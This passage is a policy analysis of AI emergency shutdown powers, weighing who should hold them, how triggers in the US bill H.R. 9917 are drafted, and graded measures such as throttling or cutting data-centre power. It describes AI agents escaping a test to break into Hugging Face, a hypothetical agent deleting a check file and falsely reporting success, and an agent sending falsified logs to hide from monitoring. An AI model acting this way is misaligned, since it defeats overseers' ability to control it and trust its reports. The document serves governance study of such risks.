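The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". The spokesperson argued that blocking a model in the UK would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing it. The government also considers companies responsible for making their products safe, and prefers to rely on its AI Security Institute and better defences for essential services. Officials are still considering whether a narrower intervention is necessary.

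Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, puts the first objection more bluntly, saying that a British switch would do nothing about systems created in the United States. This is true of a model that runs abroad, but it is less convincing against the amendment, which covers data centres in Britain. A minister could shut down a system running there, or cut off a British hospital network from a system that was damaging it, without controlling AI anywhere else. In the earlier formula, the government has shown that r is well below 1, but not that it is zero.

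On 19 October the government tabled an amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that detailed rules will follow. Because the 2026 incidents went unnoticed or unreported for so long, the amendment may do more good at first than a power to shut systems down.

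Peers have also proposed giving the power to other bodies. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes three amendments by Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, and a plan by Lord Birt for a single regulator called the Office for Cyber Resilience. The government opposes a single regulator. The Institute tests frontier models, so it would bring more knowledge to the decision than a minister's private office. But companies give it access to unreleased models partly on trust, and they might become more guarded with a tester that could also shut down their systems.

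Britain also relies on systems that other countries can shut off. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Mark Boost of the British cloud company Civo welcomes emergency powers for ministers but says reliance on foreign providers gives other countries an effective kill switch over British infrastructure. Boost has an interest in this argument because he sells a domestic alternative, but the June order, which cut off the AI Security Institute, supports his point.

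### A new department

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, described in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. The bill would ban AI that surpasses people across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

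A department that dealt only with AI could build more expertise than any existing one, and it would have no military AI contracts to protect. But it doesn't exist yet, so it couldn't respond to an emergency for some time after the bill passed.

The pause is meant to cover that gap. Covered development stays stopped under the Sanders–Casar bill until the department is ready, whereas H.R. 9917 lets a system run until an official stops it. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and Congress could do so by refusing to fund them. Nobody would have to sign an order or give a reason. The Standard also reports that companies could not modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause. Unless the bill makes an exception for repairs, this might keep a developer from retraining a model to remove a dangerous fault.

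### A regulator: the European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, already has a power over models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the broad category that includes Claude and GPT. The Commission's AI Office does the technical work. Several steps can come before an order:

1. **Alert (Article 90).** A scientific panel of independent experts can warn the AI Office that it suspects a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can also open a case without an alert.
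2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office consults a board of member-state representatives and then examines the model, or appoints outside experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or to the source code.
3. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask the developer to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers there binding.
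4. **Hearing (Article 94).** The developer has the procedural rights in EU product-safety law, which normally give it at least ten working days to respond. The Commission can act first in urgent cases, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on the third step, restriction and recall, doesn't repeat this condition and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article lets the Commission recall a model on less evidence than it needs to require a company to reduce a risk. A court would probably expect more evidence for the harsher measure, but a drafter copying the article should state that requirement explicitly.

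Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These steps suit a risk that develops over weeks. The urgency exception shortens the hearing, but the articles contain no separate emergency procedure with an official on call. The power is also limited to the European market, so the Commission can have a model withdrawn there but can't stop an American company from running it in Virginia.

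The Commission is more politically independent than a minister but less so than a court. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and no president can dismiss them for refusing to punish a company. The European Parliament can remove the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. But the Commission also negotiates trade for the EU, so a tariff dispute may make it reluctant to restrict an American model, or tempt it to restrict one.

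### Can a US agency be independent?

The Supreme Court has limited how far an American drafter could copy the Commission by creating a commission whose members the president can't dismiss at will. The Court allowed this for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), but it has since narrowed that ruling. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) it held that Congress could not protect the single director of an agency with significant executive power from dismissal at will, and in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) it applied the same rule to a housing-finance regulator.

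Multi-member commissions are losing their protection too. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025) the Court let President Trump remove members of two labour agencies while their lawsuits continued, because the agencies probably exercised considerable executive power. In September 2025 it let him remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission and agreed to consider whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. The Court has suggested that the Federal Reserve is a special case.

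Ordering a company to switch off its product is clearly an executive act, so drafters in the United States should assume that a president will be able to dismiss whoever gives the order, whatever term the statute sets. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has proposed an independent AI safety agency. Such an agency could still have expert staff and a duty to publish its reasons, but a president might dismiss its head for defying the White House.

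Federal judges don't have this problem. The Constitution lets them serve for life, and the president can't remove them.

### A court that must approve first

Surveillance law shows how prior approval can work with secret evidence. Since 1978, American officials who want to wiretap a suspected foreign agent have generally needed an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which consists of sitting federal judges. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize the wiretap first but must apply to the court within seven days.

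A judge is slower than a minister and usually knows less about AI. Courts can reduce both problems with a rota of duty judges and a panel of technical advisers, though neither would have helped with Knight Capital's 45 minutes of runaway trading. A court has fewer conflicts of interest than any department, because it doesn't buy frontier models or depend on them for military operations.

Critics call the surveillance court a rubber stamp because it rejects very few applications. Its defenders reply that officials withdraw or rewrite weak applications before the judges rule. The court usually hears only the government, because telling the target about a wiretap would defeat its purpose. But a company must know about a shutdown order to carry it out, so the judge can hear both sides, even at a few hours' notice. In June, a judge could have asked to see the Amazon report and asked Anthropic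 whether other models had the same flaw.

Judges may still give way when an official invokes national security, though the conflicting rulings on Anthropic's supply-chain designation show that some will not.

### Several holders who must agree

Another approach is to divide the power. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister signs the most intrusive surveillance warrants and a senior judge must approve them. In urgent cases the warrant takes effect at once and the judge reviews it within three working days.

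American banking law requires more people to agree before regulators can protect all of a failed bank's depositors beyond the normal insurance limit. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the deposit insurer's board must recommend it, and the Treasury Secretary then decides after consulting the president. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, and they had all agreed by Sunday evening. That is fast for so many people, but an attack as long as the one on Hugging Face would have ended before they agreed.

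A simple calculation shows what a second holder adds. Suppose each of two holders approves 90 per cent of justified orders and 20 per cent of unjustified ones, and that they judge independently:

| Rule (invented figures) | Justified orders that go ahead | Unjustified orders that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One holder decides | 90% | 20% |
| Either holder can act alone | 99% | 36% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 4% |

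Requiring both holders to agree cuts unjustified orders by four-fifths, but nearly doubles the share of justified orders that fail, from 10 to 19 per cent. This result depends on the table's assumption that the two holders decide independently. If both do what the president wants, the second adds no protection, so the consultation in H.R. 9917 would protect little against political misuse even if Congress turned it into a right of veto. A minister and a judge come much closer to meeting the assumption.

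Shared power also makes it harder to say who is to blame, especially for inaction. After a disaster, each holder can claim it was waiting for the other. A law can reduce this problem by requiring each to give a signed answer by a deadline.

### Outside assessors

The blocking power that Amodei called for in June would depend on assessments by third parties outside both the government and the company. An official would still hold the power, but one with a grudge would need an assessor's support, and a company would no longer be the only source of information about its own model.

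The proposal has some weight because it comes from the head of a company it would bind, although a large developer can also afford assessments more easily than a small rival. The value of an assessment depends largely on who chooses the assessor, who pays, and who decides what the assessor examines. OpenAI set the limits of the METR and Redwood Research study, which did not cover the company's own decision to resume testing. A public body should therefore choose the assessor and set the questions, even if the company pays.

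An assessment before release takes time, so it suits a decision on whether to allow a new model onto the market. An official could not learn from it that an agent had broken out of a test that morning. But assessors who already know the model could advise within hours, while a department that had never studied it might need days.

### The first hours and the days after

The candidates differ most in speed and independence, and those qualities matter at different times:

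| Holder | Speed | Technical knowledge | Independence from politics | Conflict of interest | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Minutes | Highest | Moderate; open to informal pressure | Loses revenue by stopping | Shareholders |
| Minister or department head | Hours | Depends on staff | Low | Government is a customer | President or parliament |
| New AI department | Hours, once it exists | Potentially high | Low in the US | Smaller | President and Congress |
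| European Commission | Weeks, or less if urgent | Growing | Moderate | Trade policy | European Parliament and EU courts |
| Court | Hours to days | Low without advisers | High | Small | Higher courts |
| Several holders | Days | Combined | Depends on who they are | Depends on who they are | Several bodies, so blame is harder to assign |

In the first hours, delay may make an order worthless, while a mistaken order does relatively little harm if someone soon reverses it. The company should stop the system itself if it can. If it won't, or hasn't noticed the danger, one named official with technical staff on call should be able to give the order. In the United States, the director of CISA is a reasonable choice for a cyberattack, if the law lets the director get advice from Commerce's model testers without waiting for a cabinet-level consultation. Requiring two signatures at this stage would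 block some justified orders while the harm was still growing.

After a few days, speed matters less, the evidence has improved, and a mistaken order has done more harm. The official who gave the order also has a reputation to defend, so someone else should then decide whether it continues. In the United States that should be a court, because the president can dismiss the other likely candidates. Outside assessors can supply the technical knowledge that judges lack. Britain could use a minister and a judge, as it does for urgent surveillance warrants, and the EU could let the Commission act at once if a court had to confirm the order soon afterwards.

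A weakness of this arrangement is that an order takes effect days before the court rules, which is long enough for an official to keep a model offline for the last weekend of an election campaign. The law can limit the damage by allowing only narrow orders at first and by letting a judge intervene sooner when the company alleges a political motive.

H.R. 9917 leaves both stages to the Secretary unless the company goes to court. If the power had been divided, Lutnick could still have restricted both Anthropic models on the evening of 12 June. He would have had to show a judge the evidence the following week to keep the restriction in place for the rest of the month.

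## Writing the trigger and the standard of evidence

In June, Lutnick restricted two models without explaining what danger they posed. A shutdown law can prevent this by requiring the official to find certain facts, called the trigger, before giving an order. The drafter has to decide whether harm that has not happened yet can count, whether to list the qualifying events or describe them in general terms, and how sure the official must be.

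### Harm, lists and certainty

Harm that has already happened is easier to prove than threatened harm. Investigators can count the deaths, and the company can dispute the count. But an official who has to wait for harm cannot help the first victims. If the trigger also covers threatened harm, the official can act earlier but has to rely on a forecast.

Laws of this kind usually require the harm to be "imminent", a word that officials can interpret too broadly. US law on hazardous materials (49 U.S.C. 5102) defines a hazard as imminent if it is substantially likely to cause death, serious injury or similar harm before the government could finish an ordinary proceeding against it. The same test would suit AI, because the only reason to have an emergency power is that the normal procedure is too slow.

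Several American proposals use threatened harm as the trigger. The FRONTIER Act would require an "imminent catastrophic risk". California's Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed ballot initiative under which a commission could issue emergency orders against "imminent catastrophic harm". The Governor of California's 18 November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), includes a recommendation that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency", but does not define the word. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need strong evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control. The proposal would have no force unless the state legislature passed it.

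CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that California's power would apply when a company refuses to contain its system. This condition would have kept the state out of Anthropic's test incidents, because Anthropic stopped its tests within a day. It works less well when the company hasn't noticed the problem, because an official would first have to tell the company and give it a chance to act. The law should therefore set a deadline, perhaps an hour, after which the state can treat silence as refusal.

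A list of events tells companies what to report and gives a court something definite to check, but it covers only the dangers its drafter thought of. A general standard can cover unforeseen dangers, but it also gives a hostile official more discretion. California's existing law on frontier models combines the two. As published by Counsel Stack, it defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition covers future harm, injuries and some human misuse. It does not cover a person who directs a model through a cyberattack step by step,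 because that attack has human oversight.

An official deciding whether to order a shutdown may be unsure about both the facts and the harm that may follow from them. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA knew what the flight-control software had done, but it estimated the chance of another crash in the next few months at only about 1 per cent. A law that required future harm to be more likely than not would rule out many orders that are worth giving under the threshold p > C/(rH). The law should therefore set a standard of proof for the facts, such as whether an agent got out of its test environment, and a separate, lower threshold for the probability of harm. H.R. 9917 sets neither, and requires only that the Secretary of Homeland Security "determine" that a covered incident has occurred.

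### The covered incident in H.R. 9917

The draft before the U.S. Congress sets out four kinds of covered incident, all of which must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults, and the draft limits the term to tests in a controlled environment that simulate real-world conditions. It does not define "other structured testing".

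The first kind is "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" the system, whether or not harm follows. An agent that disables its own stop command would qualify, as it should. But the clause does not specify who must interfere or whose instruction counts, so it might also cover an employee who ignores a manager's order to switch a system off.

Under the second clause, the system must do something that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Injuries do not count, however many there are. The $100 million threshold is hard to apply during an emergency because damage estimates usually take days or weeks. If Knight Capital's trading losses built up evenly, they passed $100 million after about ten minutes, when no regulator could have known the figure.

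The third clause, which also requires no harm, covers a system that conceals "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. A concealed capability is much harder to establish than a concealed action, which may leave evidence such as a gap in a log. A model that does badly on a test may be hiding an ability or may lack it.

The fourth kind is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The draft gives four examples:

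- disobeying the developer or operator in a context relating to critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context";
- altering operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation;
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The word "including" introduces these examples, so they do not limit the definition. Reuters' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers* describes the scenario as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend, but the general clause does not mention risk and, read literally, covers any unintended goal.

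### Too narrow and too broad

The draft restricts action against dangerous malfunctions too tightly, while allowing it against trivial disobedience. If a hospital's AI system miscalculated drug doses, the loss-of-control clause probably would not apply, because the system would be making mistakes rather than pursuing a goal of its own. The Secretary would have to wait until ten patients had died or the damage had reached $100 million. Yet the Secretary could act at once against a system that pursued an unintended but harmless goal.

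The draft also covers human misuse unevenly. If a criminal asks a chatbot how to break into a bank and then does it himself, the chatbot has pursued no goal, so the incident is covered only if the losses are enormous. If he sends an agent to do the break-in, coverage under the loss-of-control clause depends on whether he is an "operator", which the draft does not define. If he is one, the agent is pursuing a goal that its operator intended, and the clause does not apply. But the draft elsewhere refers to "each operator or user", which suggests that an ordinary customer is only a user. In that case, neither the developer nor the operator would have intended the agent's goal, and the clause might apply.

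A court would probably take the words "has occurred" in the emergency power literally, because the draft uses forward-looking language elsewhere but not there. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary must consider graduated measures for a "credible risk" of a covered incident. The Secretary may also refer a company to the Attorney General when a violation of the law is "about to occur".

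The Secretary would not always have to wait for harm, because the bill's list of covered incidents includes interference and concealment, which are warning signs. But the list leaves out other warnings that are at least as serious. If thieves stole a model's weights, or tests showed that a model could design a pathogen, the Secretary would have no covered incident to act on.

Supporters can also point out that any order must be proportionate, so the Secretary could not lawfully shut down a major model over a trivial mistake. But a company would have to obey a disproportionate order while it objected. The definition also determines what companies must report, because they have to notify the Secretary of every covered incident within 15 days. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and pursue some unintended goal in 1 in 10,000 of them. On a literal reading of the definition,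 the company would have to file 100 reports a day, and the few important ones would be hard to find.

### Three test cases

The first case is the July breach of Hugging Face. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* concludes that it would "probably not" trigger the emergency power, because the models were taking part in a structured cybersecurity test. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reads the exclusion for such tests the same way. The breach does not meet the harm clause either. Fox News reports that the intruder reached limited internal datasets and several service credentials, and that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models.

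The Secretary could answer that the break-in happened on Hugging Face's computers, which were not part of any test, and that OpenAI no longer had a controlled environment once its agents got out. This argument is reasonable for red-teaming but weaker for "other structured testing", which the draft does not limit to controlled environments. The Secretary would also have to show an unintended goal. DW reports that the agent broke in to try to fulfil its task, and Thierer similarly described to Reason a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI intended its agents to solve the test, but not by attacking another company.

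The jailbreak concern of June 2026 would not meet the trigger in H.R. 9917. A safeguard failed to stop Fable 5 from doing what Amazon's researchers asked, but the researchers found the way around it and the model did not alter it. The researchers may also have been doing structured testing, and nobody has reported any deaths or large losses. The other reported concern, that a China-linked group might copy Mythos, would not meet the trigger either, because the clause on weights covers only a system that gains access to its own weights. The bill would therefore not have authorised the June order, even though its sponsors cited that order and the Hugging Face breach when they introduced it.

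For the third case, imagine that a software company asks an AI agent to repair a program and tells it not to change the files that check whether the program works. The agent can't make the program pass one of the checks, so it deletes the file containing that check and reports that the repair is finished. An employee restores the file from a backup five minutes later. The testing exclusion does not apply because the agent was doing ordinary work. On a literal reading, the agent pursued an unintended goal, and the Secretary could treat the deletion as a loss of control. A court might avoid this result by reading the general words in light of the four serious examples that follow them.

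| | Hugging Face breach | June jailbreak | Deleted file (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten deaths or $100 million in damage? | None known | None known | No |
| Unintended goal? | Arguable | No | Arguable |
| Outside structured testing? | Arguable | Probably not | Yes |
| Covered incident? | Probably not | No | Arguable |

In both the Hugging Face breach and the case of the deleted file, the agent had a legitimate objective and chose a forbidden way to reach it. Both cases are a loss of control if "goal" includes the steps along the way, and neither is if it means only the final objective. Either way, the word treats a break-in at another company the same as a deleted file, so the definition needs a separate requirement of actual or threatened harm.

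### Triggers in stock markets

Stock exchanges avoid most of these arguments by halting trading when prices fall by a fixed percentage, so no official has to decide whether the fall is justified. In the United States, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent halts it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

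Regulators introduced these "circuit breakers" after the crash of October 1987. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* notes that before 2020 they had halted the market only once, on 27 October 1997. The "flash crash" of May 2010 did not trigger them, because the Dow Jones index fell about 9 per cent, mostly within minutes, and the first threshold was then 10 per cent. IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020) describes how regulators later lowered the thresholds and switched from the Dow to the S&P 500. In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7 per cent threshold on four days, the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, but never the 13 per cent threshold.

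China's stock market circuit breaker failed within a week. From 4 January 2016, a move of 5 per cent in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

Critics blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who see a halt approaching rush to sell before they are locked in. The timing in China fits this explanation, since prices fell from the first threshold to the second within minutes of trading resuming. But investors were already worried about the economy and the currency, and nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without the rule. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen and co-authors, uses a theoretical model to compare markets with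 and without a circuit breaker. According to MIT Sloan's description, a circuit breaker generally lowers prices in the model. This shows how a magnet effect could arise, but not how much of the fall in China it caused.

The American evidence from March 2020 is mixed, and on balance more favourable to the halts:

- The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that price falls seemed to speed up towards the threshold, as a magnet effect would predict. On three of the four days, however, the market then steadied near 7 per cent for most of the day.
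- The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which suggests the opposite. It is the exchanges' trade body, so it has an interest in the result.
- *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the stocks that had fallen hardest.
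- The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and industry advisers wrote at the request of an SEC official, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

China's two thresholds for halting stock trading were only two percentage points apart, so traders had little time to use what they had learned during the pause. The American thresholds are six and seven points apart. A shutdown law should likewise leave time between a first order and a wider one, so that the official can find out whether the first was enough.

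AI has no equivalent of a stock index, which is public, continuously updated and agreed on by everyone. An index also measures what regulators worry about, a sudden fall in prices. Computing power is the closest AI has to an agreed measure, but it shows how much work went into training a model, not what the model is doing today. A threshold based on it also goes out of date. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that under H.R. 10538 the secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold of 10²⁵ operations every year. Deaths and losses measure harm directly, but officials learn the totals too late.

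Basing a shutdown order on a count of alarms or incidents would be faster than relying on an official's judgment, but the company chooses what its monitors look for. A company close to the limit could make its monitors less sensitive, and an honest company with good monitors would reach the limit before a careless one. Counts work better for internal pauses. For example, a company could automatically pause an agent after three attempts to reach a forbidden network. A government order affects many more people, so an official still has to judge the evidence.

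### A graded standard

American police may stop someone briefly on reasonable suspicion, under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), but they need probable cause to make an arrest. A shutdown law can follow the same pattern and demand stronger evidence as an order becomes wider or longer. This follows from the threshold formula, because narrow and short orders cost less. For a US law in which the director of CISA gives the first order and a court decides whether it continues, the wording might be:

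> (1) The Director may order a narrow restriction for up to 72 hours if recorded facts give reasonable grounds to suspect that an AI system is causing serious harm, or poses a real risk of causing it before a court could hear the case. If no narrow restriction would prevent the harm, the Director may suspend the whole system for up to 24 hours. (2) A court may extend or widen the order if the facts are more likely than not to be true and show a substantial risk of serious harm that a narrower order would not prevent. (3) A court may suspend a whole system for more than 14 days in total only if clear and convincing evidence establishes those facts. (4) "Serious harm" means death or serious injury to ten or more people, or losses of $100 million or more from physical damage or from unauthorised access to or disruption of computer systems. It does not matter whether the system acts by itself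 or a person directs it. (5) Conduct during a test counts once the system has reached a computer outside the test environment.

"Reasonable grounds to suspect" means specific facts that point to a danger, not just a hunch. "Clear and convincing" evidence makes a fact highly probable. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court required this standard for committing someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely. In the sample wording, the standard applies only to the facts, so a court could keep a system suspended over a moderate risk of an enormous disaster if the evidence for that risk were clear and convincing. The time periods are illustrative.

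Under this wording, the Director could have acted on the Hugging Face breach as soon as anyone knew whose agents were responsible, because the agents had reached outside computers and held working credentials. The June jailbreak might have justified a 72-hour restriction on writing exploit code, if the Director had specific reasons to think that Fable 5 gave attackers significant new help. To extend the order, the government would have had to answer Anthropic's evidence that other models could do the same. The deleted file would never qualify, because it poses no real risk of serious harm.

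Grading causes a problem when the danger is real but hard to prove. A restricted system produces fewer records of dangerous behaviour, so the order can deprive the court of evidence it needs three days later. The law could deal with this by requiring the company to preserve its logs and let government testers run the system in a closed environment while the restriction lasts.

A more serious objection is that officials will start with a narrow, easily justified order and then renew it out of habit. Emergency powers have a poor record in this respect. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it every year more than four decades later. If a week passes without harm under an AI order, officials can credit the order and renew it, although there would also have been no harm if the danger had never existed. The sample wording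 could add that a lack of harm during an order is not, by itself, evidence for extending it. That sentence and the higher standards of proof will restrain officials only if the judge examines the facts afresh at each renewal and the order lapses when nobody proves them.

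## Choosing how much to switch off, and making sure the order can be carried out

If a wider order needs stronger evidence, an official who wants to act early has to know which narrower measures exist and whether anyone can carry them out.

### From one account to a whole data centre

Feldgoise and colleagues sort the options into "intervention levels", from the chips and buildings an AI system needs to the software and network connections it acts through. Interventions at the same level can differ in how much they stop. A network operator can block a single internet address or cut the connections between many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

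The times in this table are rough estimates. Except where stated, they assume that the company has already built and tested the tool.

| Measure | Who can do it | How fast | What else stops | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Developer | Minutes | That customer's legitimate work | Yes, within minutes |
| Disable a capability | Developer | Minutes if a filter exists, weeks if not | Everyone's legitimate use of that capability | Yes |
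| Throttle | Developer or cloud company | Minutes | Urgent work that cannot run slowly | Yes |
| Return to an earlier model | Developer | Minutes to hours if the old model is ready to run | Products that need the newer model | Yes |
| Stop inference | Developer or cloud company | Minutes to hours | Every customer's work | Yes, though restarting may take hours |
| Disconnect chips | Cloud company or data-centre operator | Minutes to hours | Other work on the same chips | Yes, except for unsaved work |
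| Disconnect a data centre | Its operator, network companies or the electricity utility | Minutes to hours if they cooperate, days or longer if a court must order it | The work of every tenant in the building | Slowly, and a sudden loss of power can damage data |

A narrow measure can take longer to put in place than a broad one. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models within hours, but training a classifier to block the jailbreak took up to 18 days. If the tool for a narrow measure does not exist yet, an official may have to order a broader measure for a few days and replace it once the company has built the tool.

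Throttling works against harm that takes many requests. If an agent is trying stolen passwords at 1,000 companies a day and the developer cuts its speed to a tenth, it reaches only 100 a day, and the other companies have more time to protect themselves. Throttling does not help when a single answer is dangerous, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

Returning to an earlier model helps only if that model lacks the fault. Anthropic's tests in June found that the older Claude Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so going back to it would not have removed the ability that worried officials.

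The best way to shut down an AI agent may be to cut off its access to other systems. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including revoking the agent's credentials, ending its session, restricting its network access and removing particular permissions. Some tools for this are already on sale. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, though this is the vendor's own claim.

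### The measures in H.R. 9917

The draft before the U.S. Congress would require only one gentle measure as part of the shutdown capability, the suspension of particular accounts or patterns of use. The Secretary of Homeland Security would only have to "consider" the others when writing the rules. These include throttling, disabling a capability, and moving operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version.

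Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that legislators want "a graduated response, depending on the specific harm". The draft does not guarantee a graduated response, because the Secretary could consider throttling, leave it out of the rules, and still comply. An emergency order must be proportionate, but if the company never built the proportionate measure, the Secretary would have to choose between an excessive order and no order. Anthropic's lack of a nationality check created a similar problem in June. Adding the gentler measures to the list of required capabilities would fix this.

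The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but again only when writing the rules. Hospitals and power companies may start to depend on a model after the rules are written, so the draft should require the same check before each order.

### Cutting the electricity

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could cut a data centre's power quickly and lawfully, a step people often suggest as a last resort.

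The white paper sets out a series of escalating responses to an out-of-control AI system. The first is detection, followed by revoking the system's credentials or voluntarily disconnecting it from the network. Next, the developer shuts down the model, or the data-centre operator shuts down the facility. If they fail, the government can try to force network companies to disconnect the site. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly step. An official would need it only if the people in charge of the software were unwilling or unable to act, if the system had compromised their tools, or if they could not agree in time that they had lost control.

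The paper illustrates this with a moderately dangerous agent whose location officials can identify. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

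Colgan and colleagues find five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. An agent is hard to locate partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the agent can run at many smaller and less visible sites.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, has had at least three events of this kind:

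- **July 2024:** a momentary fault on a power line led 60 data centres, using 1.5 gigawatts between them, to switch to their own generators. They did not switch back automatically and stayed off the grid for hours, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей*.
- **February 2025:** about 40 data centres switched to backup power when another line malfunctioned, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by alchristie, in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. The same report puts the number in July 2024 at about 70.
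- **July 2026:** after a line failed in Ashburn, data centres using more than 3 gigawatts left the grid within seconds. That was about 3 per cent of demand on the regional grid, which ServerNews says remained reliable. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, argues that the event shows the need for rules on how data centres behave during a fault.

In these events, the data centres' own protective equipment switched them to backup power, and nobody was trying to turn the computers off. The events show that an AI system may keep running for hours if only its grid power is cut, but they don't show how long a data centre could run if an order also covered its generators and fuel.

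The legal obstacle is more basic. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting a building because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere. The white paper excludes agents that can move faster than officials can find them, because cutting the power would probably not stop them.

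Cutting the electricity would help in only a few cases. The AI agent would have to be in one known building and unable to move elsewhere quickly, and nobody who controls the software could or would stop it. Even then, switching off the rented machines it runs on would be more precise than cutting electricity to every tenant. A legal power to give data-centre operators fast orders would therefore be more useful than one over electricity utilities.

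H.R. 9917 would probably not help in the Brown scenario. The mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from the technology, and the data-centre operator only rents out machines. The bill covers the developer, but the developer cannot control the licensed copy. The rules could require developers to keep a way to stop every copy they license, but a drafter who wants that should write it into the bill.

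### Copies beyond a government's reach

A government can order cloud companies and download sites in its territory to remove an open-weight model, and it can order internet providers to block foreign sites that offer it. But copies on private machines and in other countries remain.

How much this matters depends on whether the source of the harm would move to another host. Suppose 100 companies host a copy of a model, 60 of them are in the United States, and all 60 obey an order to remove it. If the harm comes from careless customers who won't look for another host, the order might prevent about 60 per cent of it. But a criminal or an agent that can switch hosts needs only one of the remaining 40, so r, the share of harm prevented, may be close to zero.

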